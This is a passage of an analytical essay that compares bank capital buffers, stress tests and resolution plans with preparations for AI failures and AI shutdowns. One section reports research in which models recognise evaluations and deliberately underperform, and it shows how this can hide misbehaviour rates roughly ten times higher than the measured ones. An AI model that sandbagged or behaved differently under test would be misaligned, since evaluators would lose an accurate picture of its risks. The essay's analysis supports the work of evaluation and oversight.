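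Capital did make a difference once a crisis had begun. Jordà and colleagues divided 210 recessions into ordinary ones and those that came within two years of a banking crisis. They split the crisis recessions by whether banks had started with more or less capital than average. The table shows output per person compared with its peak before the recession.

| Years after the peak | Ordinary recession | Banking crisis, more capital | Banking crisis, less capital |
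|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8% | −3.2% | −3.0% |
| 3 | 2.1% | −1.6% | −5.5% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 2.2% | −4.2% |

In the first year, crisis recessions looked much the same whether banks had more or less capital. By the fifth, countries with better-capitalised banks had passed their previous peak, while the others were still well below it. Lending also recovered faster where banks had more capital, which probably explains part of the difference. The pattern held when the economists left out the 2008 crisis and, a little less clearly, when they allowed for differences between decades.

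The comparison adjusts for growth, inflation, interest rates and similar conditions, but not for the size of government rescues, which may explain some of the apparent effect of capital. Even so, it is fairly good evidence that capital limits the damage from a crisis. There is almost no evidence that capital prevents one. An AI safety buffer might also limit the damage from incidents without making them less frequent. A regulator who judged it by the number of incidents could then conclude that it had failed, even if it had halved the time hospitals and businesses took to recover.

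### The pandemic

The 2020 pandemic is the best recent test of the claim that capital can absorb a shock from any source, because it began outside the financial system. Most banks came through with capital ratios well above their requirements.

During the pandemic, governments and central banks supported households and firms on a huge scale, so many borrowers who might have defaulted kept paying. Authorities also lowered capital requirements and restricted dividends. Suppose a bank could survive a loss of 33, would have lost 40 without government help, and actually lost 5. Its capital ratio would look healthy afterwards, even though its buffer was too small to cover the loss it would have taken without that help. The pandemic is therefore weak evidence of whether buffers were large enough. It is better evidence of how banks behave when they expect heavy losses, because researchers can compare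 banks in the same country that had the same public support but different amounts of capital.

These comparisons mostly use headroom, the capital a bank has above all its minimum requirements and buffers. If banks were willing to use their buffers, a bank with little headroom could keep lending as freely as its rivals.

In its 2022 evaluation, the Basel Committee concluded that banks with little headroom generally lent less. It drew partly on a study by Berróspide and colleagues, who matched 16 American banking groups with about 54,000 firms that borrowed from them. During the pandemic, groups with below-median headroom held back lending to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percentage points compared with the other groups, and were 4.6 percentage points more likely to end their relationship with a borrower.

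Couaillier and colleagues found a larger effect in the euro area, where the quarter of banks with the least headroom cut their supply of credit to companies by about 3.5 percentage points relative to other banks. Companies that depended on those banks also borrowed less overall. If they had replaced the lost credit elsewhere, the banks' caution would have done the economy little harm.

Duncan and colleagues, however, found no significant link between American banks' buffers at the end of 2019 and their lending in 2020, which they considered consistent with the absence of a credit crunch. The Basel Committee analysed up to 152 banks in 20 countries and found that those with more headroom lent more. The link was no longer significant once the committee adjusted for other differences between banks, which also reduced the sample to 126. Its twice-yearly data were too infrequent to show much about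 a shock that unfolded within weeks. Studies that matched banks with individual borrowers are better suited to the question, and they suggest a modest but real reluctance to lend.

Lowering capital requirements during the pandemic seems to have supported lending. The Basel Committee found that when authorities cut requirements other than the countercyclical buffer by 1 percentage point, a bank's lending grew roughly 1 to 3 points faster over the half-year, depending on what else the analysis adjusted for. It found weaker evidence for releasing the countercyclical buffer, because the apparent effect disappeared after adjusting for the banks' characteristics. Few countries had much of that buffer to release, since most had tied it to lending booms, so the pandemic is a poor test of what a larger buffer would have done.

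Releasing capital buffers may also have a limited effect on total lending, because it mainly helps banks with little capital above their requirements. A model of Canadian banking by Ríos-Rull and colleagues produced this result on average, though releasing buffers well above 2.5% had a larger effect.

### Why banks don't use their buffers

The rules let banks use their buffers, but banks treat the top of the buffer much like a legal minimum. Couaillier studied the capital targets that 70 euro-area banks set for themselves and found that the banks responded to buffer requirements at least as strongly as to legal minimums. They even responded to supervisors' guidance, although a bank that falls short of it faces no automatic limit on payouts.

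One likely reason banks hesitated to use their buffers is that they feared how investors would react. A bank that uses its buffer may have to cut its dividend, and during the 2007–09 crisis, the shares of banks that cut dividends tended to do badly. In 2020, the prices of certain bank bonds fell further at banks closer to the payout limits, probably because investors worried that the banks would skip interest payments.

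Banks also can't be sure how supervisors will react or how long a crisis will last. A bank that uses half its buffer in the first month has less protection if the second month is worse, so banks have reason to use their buffers cautiously.

The leverage ratio can also keep a bank from using its buffers. The second bank in the first section had assets of 1,000 but risk-weighted assets of 280. If it lost money, it would reach the 3% leverage minimum before it had used any of its risk-weighted buffer. The Basel Committee checked 144 banks in 2021 and found that the average bank could use 73% of its buffers before breaching the leverage minimum, and that about one in ten could use none.

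There are few reassuring examples of banks using their buffers. When the Basel Committee surveyed supervisors, eight of 20 jurisdictions reported that banks had fallen into their buffers since 2017, with 26 banks involved in all. Most appeared to be small, and they had generally fallen into their buffers because of losses or other trouble, not because they had decided to keep lending. Four were handed over to the authorities that wind down failing banks, and two others had found buyers or were looking for them. This record gives investors some reason to treat buffer use as a bad sign.

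Evidence from an older American system suggests that the reluctance can last for years. The system classed a bank as "well capitalised" only if its total capital was at least 10% of risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee compared 325 banks that fell below 10% between late 2008 and 2010, but never below 8%, with 596 that came close to 10% but stayed above it. The banks that fell below 10% lent less for an extended period, even after adjustments for size, profits and loan losses. They had also expanded faster before the crisis, so bad loans, rather than the threshold, may explain some of the later weakness in lending.

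AI developers could show the same reluctance. If a company had to announce that it was calling on its emergency engineers, customers might take this as a sign of serious failure, and the company might wait too long even if no rule penalised it for acting. Regular drills would help because customers would also see the engineers at work in ordinary times.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

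In March 2023 two large banks collapsed within days of each other, although both had reported comfortable capital ratios. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, had common equity equal to about 12% of its risk-weighted assets. Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, had about 14%.

SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-dated government-backed bonds. These bonds carry little risk of default, so the rules gave them low risk weights, but their market price falls when interest rates rise. Over 40% of SVB's assets were securities it said it would hold until they matured, which accounting rules let it value at roughly what it had paid. By the end of 2022 their market value was about $15 billion below that value. The bank's capital ratio did not include this loss, which was nearly as large as its $16 billion of equity.

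A bank can fail because of losses on bonds that it could otherwise have held to maturity. Suppose it has assets of 1,000, capital of 60, and bonds that it bought for 500 and could now sell for only 430. If its depositors stay, it eventually gets its 500 back, though it earns too little interest in the meantime. But if they expect it to fail, they may withdraw so much that it has to sell every bond. It then loses 70, which is more than its capital, and owes more than it owns.

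Over 90% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so its depositors had good reason to worry. On Wednesday 8 March, the bank announced that it needed to raise money to cover losses. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on Thursday, roughly a quarter of its deposits, and had asked for about $100 billion more by the time regulators closed the bank on Friday. By comparison, Continental Illinois, whose 1984 rescue popularised the phrase "too big to fail", lost about 30% of its funding in ten days.

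The official stress test would not have caught the problem, because the Fed's main scenario in 2022 combined a recession with very low interest rates, and SVB was not due to take the test until 2024 anyway. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks. It also found that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about those they did identify. Earlier loosening of the rules had lowered SVB's capital and liquidity requirements. The Fed judged that stricter requirements might not have saved SVB but would probably have made it more resilient (quoted in regreport.info, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

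Credit Suisse had a different weakness, in that customers no longer trusted it after years of losses and scandals. They withdrew about 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last quarter of 2022, and the run resumed after SVB failed. At both banks, the capital ratio was a poor guide to whether the bank could survive a loss of confidence.

### The emergency measures

By Sunday evening, American authorities had promised to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, including those with deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit. A new Federal Reserve programme lent to banks for up to a year against the full face value of eligible bonds, so a bank could pay its depositors without selling the bonds at a loss. In the example above, the bank could borrow about 500 against its bonds instead of selling them for 430.

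Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion, compared with $1 billion or less in most years. Banks finance the fund through premiums, but the Treasury and the Federal Reserve backed the operation.

The Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, the other giant Swiss bank, to take over Credit Suisse. According to *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026), the Swiss National Bank provided $108 billion of emergency funding, the government offered about $10 billion of protection against losses, and the authorities wiped out $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds. Credit Suisse's shareholders did not get a vote. The merged bank had a balance sheet about twice the size of Switzerland's annual output.

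### Why the resolution plans went unused

Resolution plans should have made these improvised measures unnecessary. After 2008, Congress required large financial companies to write plans for their own orderly failure. It also let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and closes failed banks, take over a large financial group if ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. From 2012 to 2023, the FDIC received 914 plans from 163 institutions. In the early years, a company could spend up to a million staff hours a year on its plan.

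SVB filed its first plan in 2022. The Swiss regulator approved Credit Suisse's emergency plans a year before the bank collapsed and called them "effective and ready to implement".

Zhang gives two reasons why officials turned to rescues instead. First, a plan for one bank does not reassure customers of the others. If depositors everywhere fear their bank is next, officials need something that covers every bank, as deposit insurance does. Second, officials don't want to try an untested procedure in a panic, when a mistake could cause a recession. In the first days, they also can't tell whether they are dealing with one badly run bank or the start of a general crisis. SVB had an unusual number of uninsured depositors, but rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds at every bank.

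The second reason explains the Swiss case better than the first. Zhang considers Credit Suisse's trouble specific to that bank, which is the situation the plans were designed for, and the Financial Stability Board later found that the Swiss authorities could have used their plans. They chose the merger because it offered immediate certainty. They worried about the effects of imposing losses on investors, and about whether customers would trust a reorganised Credit Suisse.

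The American plan was of some use. SVB's plan included selling the whole bank, and the FDIC moved the business into a temporary bank and sold it to First Citizens about two weeks later. But the plan included no way to stop depositors at other banks from running in the meantime, so the government had to provide one.

The panic of 2023 can also be read more favourably. First Republic, another large bank, failed that spring, but the panic did not become a general banking crisis, and most banks never needed to borrow from the emergency programme. Higher capital since 2008 may have helped by leaving most banks clearly solvent, which makes it safer for a central bank to lend to them.

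That is plausible, but the support arrived within three days, so nobody knows how the other banks would have fared without it. The 2023 failures fit the long-run evidence that capital limits the damage but does not stop a panic. They also show that regulators can have a detailed plan and still not use it.

Zhang wants officials to get more practice with the special takeover regime. He would lower its threshold from $250 billion of assets to something like $25 billion, so that they could use it on companies whose failure would be serious but not catastrophic. As evidence that practice works, he points to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. The Fed took nine months to set up six programmes in the 2008 crisis, but two months to launch thirteen in 2020, when it could copy the earlier ones.

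### What banks can rely on and AI users cannot

A bank's capital is only the first of several defences. Deposit insurance gives most customers no reason to run. A central bank can lend to a solvent bank that has run short of cash, and it can create as much of its own currency as it needs. If losses are too large for either to help, the government can put in public money. Without these other defences, banks would need much more capital, and even the 30% capital ratios of the late nineteenth century did not prevent crises.

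AI has no comparable institutions, but it may not need all of them. Bank runs grow because the last depositors to withdraw may lose their money. A hospital doesn't lose access to an AI model when another hospital stops using it, so a guarantee to customers would solve a problem that AI mostly does not have. But a guarantee can't stop a model from corrupting files, and a central bank can't quickly create experienced engineers.

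The right emergency response also depends on whether the developer has run out of money or its models are causing serious harm, since either can happen without the other.

| | Bankrupt developer, working models | Solvent developer, harmful models |
|---|---|---|
| First aim | Keep the service running | Stop the model or limit what it can do |
| Model files | Protect them from deletion and theft | Isolate them, keeping a copy for investigators |
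| What users need | The same service under a new operator | A different model, or a way to work without one |
| Main cost | Running the computers and paying the staff | Repairing the damage and compensating victims |

### Taking over a bankrupt developer

The first case resembles a bank failure, and New Consensus's *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* would treat it as one. A council of American regulators would decide which AI and computing companies were systemically important, based on their size, their links to finance, how much essential services relied on them, and how hard they would be to replace. If one of these companies became insolvent or was likely to, a new federal agency modelled on the FDIC would take control. It would remove the managers, wipe out the shareholders' equity and keep the service running. A failed model developer would then become a public research institute, and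 a failed cloud company would become a public utility.

The companies would have to prepare by documenting their systems, placing their code with a third party and planning how to keep critical services available. The agency could forbid a failing company from deleting its models, even if a contract or the company's own shutdown policy required deletion. This would prevent a bankruptcy court from selling a powerful model to the highest bidder, which might be a foreign rival.

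A tax on advanced chips and large training runs, together with premiums that rise with a company's risk, would help pay for this. New Consensus does not estimate how much these would raise. Its estimate for a parallel fund for banks is doubtful. It expects a 0.05% charge on the largest banks' deposits to raise $15 billion to $20 billion a year, but that would require $30 trillion to $40 trillion in deposits, far more than all American banks hold.

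The AI fund would need to be large, because a bankrupt developer would probably be spending far more than it earned, and the agency would have to cover the difference to keep the service running. The agency could save much of that money by stopping work on new models, but that would give the best researchers a reason to leave. New Consensus would ban mass layoffs at the converted institutions and let them offer competitive pay, but researchers could still leave.

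The proposal is a reasonable answer to bankruptcy, though a government that struggled to use its resolution plans for banks might hesitate to use this one too. It is less suitable for dealing with harmful models, because insolvency triggers the takeover and the agency's main duty is to keep services running. The power to override a shutdown would be useful if a bankrupt company wanted to delete a safe model that hospitals relied on, but it could be dangerous if the company was shutting the model down because it had found the model unsafe.

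The hardest case is one in which a model causes, say, $20 billion of damage and the claims bankrupt its developer. The new operator would take over a model that may cause more damage but that thousands of customers still depend on. A law would need to put the duty to stop harm before the duty to keep the service running.

### Stopping and repairing harmful models

If a model itself is causing harm, the quickest response is to shut it down. This prevents further damage but also cuts off everyone who was using the model safely. President Roosevelt's bank holiday of 1933 was similarly broad, closing every American bank while officials decided which were sound enough to reopen. It worked partly because it was brief and ended with a credible inspection. AI regulators would likewise need a way to decide when a model could return to service.

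They would face the hesitation Zhang describes. Suppose that on a Friday night, 20 of the 2,000 hospitals using a model report corrupted records. The cause might be a local software fault or a flaw that will reach all of them. Shutting the model down would disrupt all 2,000 for what could be a false alarm, but waiting until Monday might let the damage spread to hundreds.

An official who had never ordered a shutdown would be tempted to wait. Smaller steps would make the decision easier. For example, the official could first stop the model from changing records while still letting it read them. Officials could also practise when developers retire old models, since each retirement shows which customers have failed to prepare.

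Shared repair is the closest AI counterpart to support for a whole banking system. When several companies use the same faulty tool or testing contractor, one team could fix the problem for all. A shared emergency team funded by the industry could also help hospitals and small software companies that have no security engineers.

Companies would find it harder to share the work of fixing flaws inside their models. Two companies' models may make the same mistake for different reasons, and each company would have to retrain and test its own.

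While the repair is under way, customers could move to a substitute provider, much as SVB's deposits moved to First Citizens. But AI models are less interchangeable than bank deposits, so a hospital that switches has to test the new model and retrain its staff. The other providers also need spare computing power. Suppose three providers of equal size each use 80% of their capacity. If one fails, the other two can take on only half of its work, because each has only 20% of its capacity to spare. They could take on all of it only if each of the three normally used no more than two-thirds of its capacity.

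Switching to the surviving companies' models would not help if those models shared the original flaw. Even if they did not, more of the economy would then depend on fewer companies, as happened in Switzerland when UBS and Credit Suisse merged.

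## Whether scenario tests find what nobody expected

A regulator who wanted to know whether hospitals could cope without their AI supplier would probably run a test. The regulator would have to design it around one particular failure, but the result would be much more useful if it also held for failures nobody had imagined. Bank stress tests have a mixed record on this. Two of them produced good results for institutions that governments later had to rescue.

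### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders and guarantee the securities built from them. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to set their minimum capital with a stress test. Each company needed enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large changes in interest rates. OFHEO began enforcing the test in 2002, and both companies passed comfortably. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually put in $191 billion to keep them solvent.

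In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found two main problems with how OFHEO's model projected losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. The first was that OFHEO never updated the model while the rule was in force. Its estimates came from older mortgages, but by 2006 many lenders were asking for smaller down payments and checking incomes less carefully. The model projected losses as if these new borrowers would repay like earlier ones.

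The second problem was that OFHEO's scenario assumed house prices would fall by 13%, but they fell by 18%. That difference can matter a great deal because borrowers are much more likely to default when they owe more than the home is worth. Someone who owed 85% of the purchase price would have owed slightly less than the home's value after a 13% fall, but more than its value after an 18% fall.

Each problem led the test to underestimate losses considerably. The test also covered only the mortgages the companies already had, and left out how a housing slump would affect their later income. A 13% national fall in house prices would have looked harsh in 2002, so the scenario is easier to defend than the failure to update the model. OFHEO had to give the companies a full explanation of any change, and Frame and colleagues think this discouraged it from making any.

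### Dexia

The new European Banking Authority ran a stricter stress test in 2011, after several banks that had passed Europe's 2010 test got into trouble. It tested 90 banks and required each to keep core capital of at least 5% of risk-weighted assets through a simulated recession. Eight banks failed. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent heavily to local governments, finished with 10.4%.

The results came out in July. By October, Dexia could no longer borrow enough to keep operating. Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion and agreed with France and Luxembourg to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing by what was left of the group.

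Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing that it constantly had to renew. The test measured whether losses would use up a bank's capital, but not whether its lenders would keep lending. The scenario also left out a default by a European government, the event investors feared most that summer, and Dexia owned many bonds of the weaker governments. OFHEO had chosen the right kind of shock but made it too mild. A deeper recession in the European scenario might still not have exposed Dexia's weakness, because the test did not cover the way the bank failed.

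### Poor warnings, useful crisis tools

In a 2012 paper, Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis argued that stress tests are badly suited to giving early warning of a crisis but can be quite effective in managing one. The tests that authorities ran before 2008 had generally found banking systems sound.

Stress tests can underestimate losses partly because their models extrapolate from recent losses, which are low in a boom. If a model projects that defaults will quadruple in a recession, a recent default rate of 2% gives a projection of 8%. If a boom has pushed the rate down to 1%, the projection is only 4%, just when lenders have been least careful. The models also tend to assume that a shock twice as large does twice the damage. In a real crisis, banks and investors react to one another, so a small shock can do far more damage than the models project.

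Scenario tests work better in a crisis because officials no longer have to guess what the shock will be. Judge gives this as the reason the 2009 American test succeeded.

A calm-period test can still be a reasonable way to set a buffer, as long as officials do not mistake a good result for evidence that no crisis is coming. OFHEO's test failed even at setting a buffer, because the one it set was far too low.

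### When one scenario can stand in for another

A test can reveal a weakness to a shock outside its scenario only if both shocks do damage through the same channel. Suppose that two banks can each lose 33 before reaching the regulatory minimum, and that they have different weaknesses:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if unemployment rises by 5 points | 35 | 15 |
| Loss if interest rates rise by 3 points | 5 | 40 |

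A regulator tests two banks against a recession in which unemployment rises by 5 points. Bank A fails and has to raise capital, while Bank B passes. If an unexpected pandemic or trade embargo then puts the same number of people out of work, the test will have identified the weaker bank, because borrowers who lose their jobs stop repaying their loans whatever caused the layoffs.

Bank B passes the test but fails if interest rates jump instead. Silicon Valley Bank had this weakness. A standard recession scenario can even make such a bank look safer than it is, because interest rates usually fall in a recession, which raises the market value of its bonds.

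More capital would help either bank against either shock, but the regulator can't use the recession test to identify Bank B as the one that needs it, however severe the recession. A regulator would therefore learn more from scenarios that do damage in different ways than from recessions of different depths. These scenarios might include defaults by borrowers, a rise in interest rates, a loss of funding and a computer failure. Reverse stress tests, which start from the bank's failure, can add to the list, but any channel still missing from it stays untested.

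Likewise, a hospital that has practised working without its AI supplier is better prepared for many kinds of outage, but not for a model that keeps running and gives bad advice.

### Secret or published models

For years the Federal Reserve kept the full workings of its stress-test models from the banks, because a bank that knows how a model works can exploit its mistakes. Suppose the model projects losses of 5% on a type of property loan that would really lose 10%. If banks hold $100 million of these loans, the test misses $5 million of losses. If the banks can see the mistake, they may buy another $200 million, since the loans require too little capital for their risk, and the test would then miss $15 million.

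However, if the model is public, an outside economist can also find the mistake and the Fed can correct it. Banks also object on due process grounds, because the test result affects how much they may pay their shareholders and they can hardly contest a calculation they can't see. Industry groups sued the Fed in December 2024 for more openness and a larger say in the rules.

Both sides can cite OFHEO's failure. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), an earlier paper on the case by Frame and his co-authors, describes the test as "fully disclosed". Publishing the model did not get it corrected, and the duty to explain every change may have kept it out of date. But secrecy would not have updated the old data or made the scenario harsher. Secrecy also does not fully prevent gaming. The research that Kress and Zhang cite found that tested banks were becoming more alike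 while the Fed still kept its models secret.

The Fed chose more openness with its September 2026 rules on yearly public comment. According to a Chinese news report, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026), banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. This makes it somewhat harder for a bank to build its portfolio around a single shock.

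The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level. Much of that reduction comes from averaging each bank's last two stress test results, which also weakens the effect of a new result on the bank's buffer. If a bank takes on new risks and the projected fall in its capital ratio rises from 3 percentage points to 5, the Fed will base its buffer on a fall of 4 points in the first year.

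Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defended the rules as a way to keep the test strong. She said a transparent and more detailed test better assures the public that capital requirements reflect the risks banks take. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and, as a result, the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, objected to the whole approach. He thinks the Fed should stop setting capital requirements with a test he considers increasingly hollow, and instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

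Bowman can point to some early benefit from consultation, since Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reports that two provisions in the final framework came from public comments. Bowman's argument is stronger for models than for scenarios, because economists can check a model's equations without knowing which shock the Fed will put into them. Publishing a draft scenario does little harm if the Fed has already recorded what each bank owns, since the bank can't then rearrange its portfolio for that year's test. But if each year's scenario resembles the last, banks can prepare for the next one. Barr's worry would be most justified if consultation also made the Fed reluctant to add an unpopular scenario or to correct a model quickly, as seems to have happened at OFHEO.

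### AI models that recognise a test

In a bank stress test, the supervisor projects losses from records of who borrowed, how much and on what terms. The bank's managers can adjust its portfolio to suit the test, but the test doesn't make borrowers any more likely to repay. Evaluators of an AI model, by contrast, usually put the model in an invented situation and watch what it does. If the model recognises the situation as a test, it may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

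Models often voice suspicion that they are being tested, and in the research that Mehta cites, some deliberately underperformed when they recognised a test.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it normally would, but it may not, which makes good results harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of difficult situations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If evaluators run 400 difficult tests and the model suspects 360 of them, it would misbehave on average in two of the remaining 40, and the evaluators would report a rate of 0.5%. If the model rarely suspected a test in real use, its rate there would be close to 5%, or ten times as high.

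If evaluators looked only at the 40 cases in which the model did not suspect a test, the sample would be so small that they would have about a 13% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. They would also have to identify those cases, usually by reading the model's written reasoning. That reasoning is often incomplete, so a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real work, and they can monitor models that customers are already using. Both methods are closer than invented scenarios to what a bank supervisor does with real loans. But neither helps much with catastrophic behaviour that has never occurred in ordinary use, which invented scenarios are meant to reveal.

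### Official rehearsals of AI failures

Tests of institutions that depend on AI, or that attackers might target using AI, mostly avoid this problem. They examine whether people and backup systems can cope. It doesn't matter much whether the staff know they are in a drill, though they may perform better than in a real emergency.

Financial regulators have started to plan such tests. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that frontier AI is making cyberattacks and operational failures a more prominent threat to financial stability. It adds that shared technologies and suppliers are connecting the financial system more deeply.

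Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test of how individual firms and the wider sector respond to and recover from cyberattacks and breakdowns. In October, an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. The Bank scheduled an exercise for December on how the authorities would coordinate if several AI incidents happened at once.

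Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI turmoil is one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, though officials have not yet decided. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies as part of a deep recession.

International plans are less definite. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said in October that the G7 group of rich countries intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through their responses to an imagined crisis. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that the group had set no date. The official communiqué, as quoted in Radiocor's *G7*, mentioned only a discussion of the cyber risks from frontier models and of ways to strengthen collective preparedness. The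 G7 has some practice, since its cyber experts simulated a large attack across member countries in May.

These exercises are more like the original bank tests than AI model evaluations are. They also suit the response registry that Mengesha proposed, because a drill can show whether filed plans work together. But regulators designed the exercises mainly around attacks and outages, which people notice fairly quickly.

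### Testing markets for shared AI errors

AI systems could also cause a crisis while each one works as intended. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee worries that many AI agents could respond to the same information in the same way and move money faster than firms or regulators can react. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still sees limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. In an October survey of financial firms, 22% had introduced agents with what the survey called conditional autonomy, and only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy.

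Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, try to estimate how much such similarity would worsen a market crash. Their model multiplies three quantities and divides by a fourth:

r = φ × ρ × β ÷ λ′

Here φ is the share of institutional investors who rely on AI, ρ is how similar their AI systems' signals are, β is how strongly prices feed back into the values the systems predict, and λ′ measures how far trading moves prices. The result, r, is the ratio of each round of losses to the one before. If r is 0.2, an initial loss of 10 leads to another 2, then 0.4 and so on, for a total of 12.5. In general, the total loss is the initial loss divided by (1 − r).

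They estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. In support, they show that the overlap between American investment managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% in 2013–16 to 52% in 2017–22.

But the estimate is fragile. Meng and Chen infer their figure for φ, 0.70, from the growing similarity of portfolios rather than from a count of investors who use AI. Index funds and the rise of a few giant technology companies could also make portfolios more alike. Meng and Chen adjust for both, but they call their causal evidence suggestive. Their quarterly data on holdings also can't show how AI systems react within hours.

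If φ were 0.22, the share of British survey respondents with conditionally autonomous agents, and nothing else changed, r would fall to between 0.05 and 0.11, and the extra loss would be only 5% to 12%. The two shares measure different things, but the gap between them shows how much the estimated loss depends on φ, which nobody has measured well.

A regulator could measure the similarity more directly by giving many firms' AI systems the same invented market news and adding up the trades they would make. This would resemble the Bank of England's 2023–24 system-wide exercise, in which firms said what they would sell in a shock, but the regulator could run the AI systems through thousands of scenarios, far more than human traders would tolerate. Project Logos, which the Bank is running with the Bank for International Settlements, already studies AI agents that manage portfolios in simulated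 markets. However, an agent that recognises a simulation might trade differently in it, a problem that tests of institutions mostly avoid.

### What an informative AI stress test would need

A useful test needs a pass mark that officials set in advance, such as the capital ratio in bank tests. Mehta's robustness score would be a poor substitute because it does not measure harm. For an institution that depends on AI, the length of an interruption is easier to measure. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the board wants financial firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", or computers with nothing installed. A regulator could require a bank to do this within, say, 24 hours, and time the attempt.

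The scenarios should vary in how they do damage. One year a supplier might go offline without warning. In another, its model might slowly corrupt customer records, so the bank would have to notice the problem before its recovery time began to count. Officials could publish the pass mark and the general kinds of failure they test, while keeping the exact scenario secret until the test. Firms could then challenge the standard but couldn't rehearse for one event. Officials would also need to revise the scenarios after real incidents, and OFHEO's experience suggests the law should make this easy.

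The test should also cover many firms at once. Suppose 12 banks use the same AI supplier to check payments for fraud, and all plan to switch to the same backup if it fails. If the backup has room for only five new customers, each bank would pass a test of its own plan, but seven would be left without a supplier in a real outage.

A failed test must also have a consequence. More capital fixes a bank's capital shortfall, but it would not restore a payment system. A bank that took three days to restore payments instead of one might have to hire staff, pay for reserved computing power or rely less on one supplier, and then repeat the test by a fixed date.

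Binding consequences can make a test less informative, because firms will try to pass it rather than learn from it, and officials may hesitate to include a scenario that many would fail. This is part of Appel's objection to the American test. A regulator could reduce this problem by looking for new kinds of failure in exploratory exercises without penalties, then adding those failures to the binding test a year or two later. The seven banks without a backup would have time to find one, and a regulator who found the shortage would have less reason to keep quiet about it.

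## Who would keep the buffers in place

A regulator can order seven banks without a backup supplier to arrange one, but someone has to keep that order in force through the years when the main supplier works perfectly. The buffer in an earlier example costs $4 million a year and protects against a disaster that happens about once in 20 years. An official who scrapped it would save $16 million over a four-year term and have about an 81% chance (0.95 to the fourth power) of leaving office before the disaster came. The companies that pay for a buffer know its cost, but most of the people it protects have never heard of it.

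### What supports bank buffers

Bank buffers depend largely on central banks, which politicians can't easily overrule. The Federal Reserve's governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and the law lets a president remove them only for cause. The Fed doesn't rely on Congress for a yearly budget. It employs its own examiners and economists, can demand a bank's records, and can stop payouts to shareholders. In June 2020 it barred large banks from buying back shares and capped their dividends, before anyone knew how bad the pandemic's losses would be.

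The Basel Committee can't make a country adopt its standards or punish one that doesn't. It compares its members' rules with the standards and publishes grades. In 2014 it graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the EU kept much of what the committee had criticised.

Countries mostly follow the Basel Committee's standards even though they aren't legally binding, partly because investors and foreign regulators distrust banks from places with weak rules. Stress tests also spread without a treaty, because other central banks wanted to repeat the American success of 2009. But cooperation weakens when the United States, the largest member, hesitates. The committee agreed on the last part of Basel III in 2017, and Britain delayed its version until January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do.

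### Whether independence made stress tests credible

Some admirers of the stress tests attribute their success to central banks' independence, because a regulator who answers to politicians might go easier on the banks. They contrast the Fed with OFHEO, which needed Congress to approve its budget and supervised two companies known for their lobbying. They also point to Europe, where a committee of regulators and then a new agency ran the disappointing tests of 2010 and 2011. When the European Central Bank took over in 2014, it found that 25 banks were short of capital by a total of €25 billion.

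Neither comparison isolates the effect of independence. In 2014 the European examiners also went through the banks' loan files, and by then the worst of the panic had passed. An independent agency could have made OFHEO's mistakes too, and the Fed's 2022 scenario did not include the rise in interest rates that led to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The 2009 test fits the claim poorly, because the Treasury, a political department, announced it and supplied the money that made it believable.

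The weakest evidence is the Fed's review of SVB's failure, in which staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks. The Fed has an interest in blaming politics, and much of the pressure came through its own leaders, whom presidents appoint. Schneider and colleagues offer better evidence. They found that large banks were, if anything, more likely to fail the Fed's yearly reviews than other banks with similar results in its models. That counts against favouritism towards large banks, though it doesn't show that independence prevented it.

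Independence probably helps officials announce a result that banks dislike, but it does much less to keep a policy in place when the officials change. In February 2025 an executive order put the Fed's bank regulation, though not its monetary policy, under White House review. That October the Fed announced plans to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30%.

### The pressure to loosen

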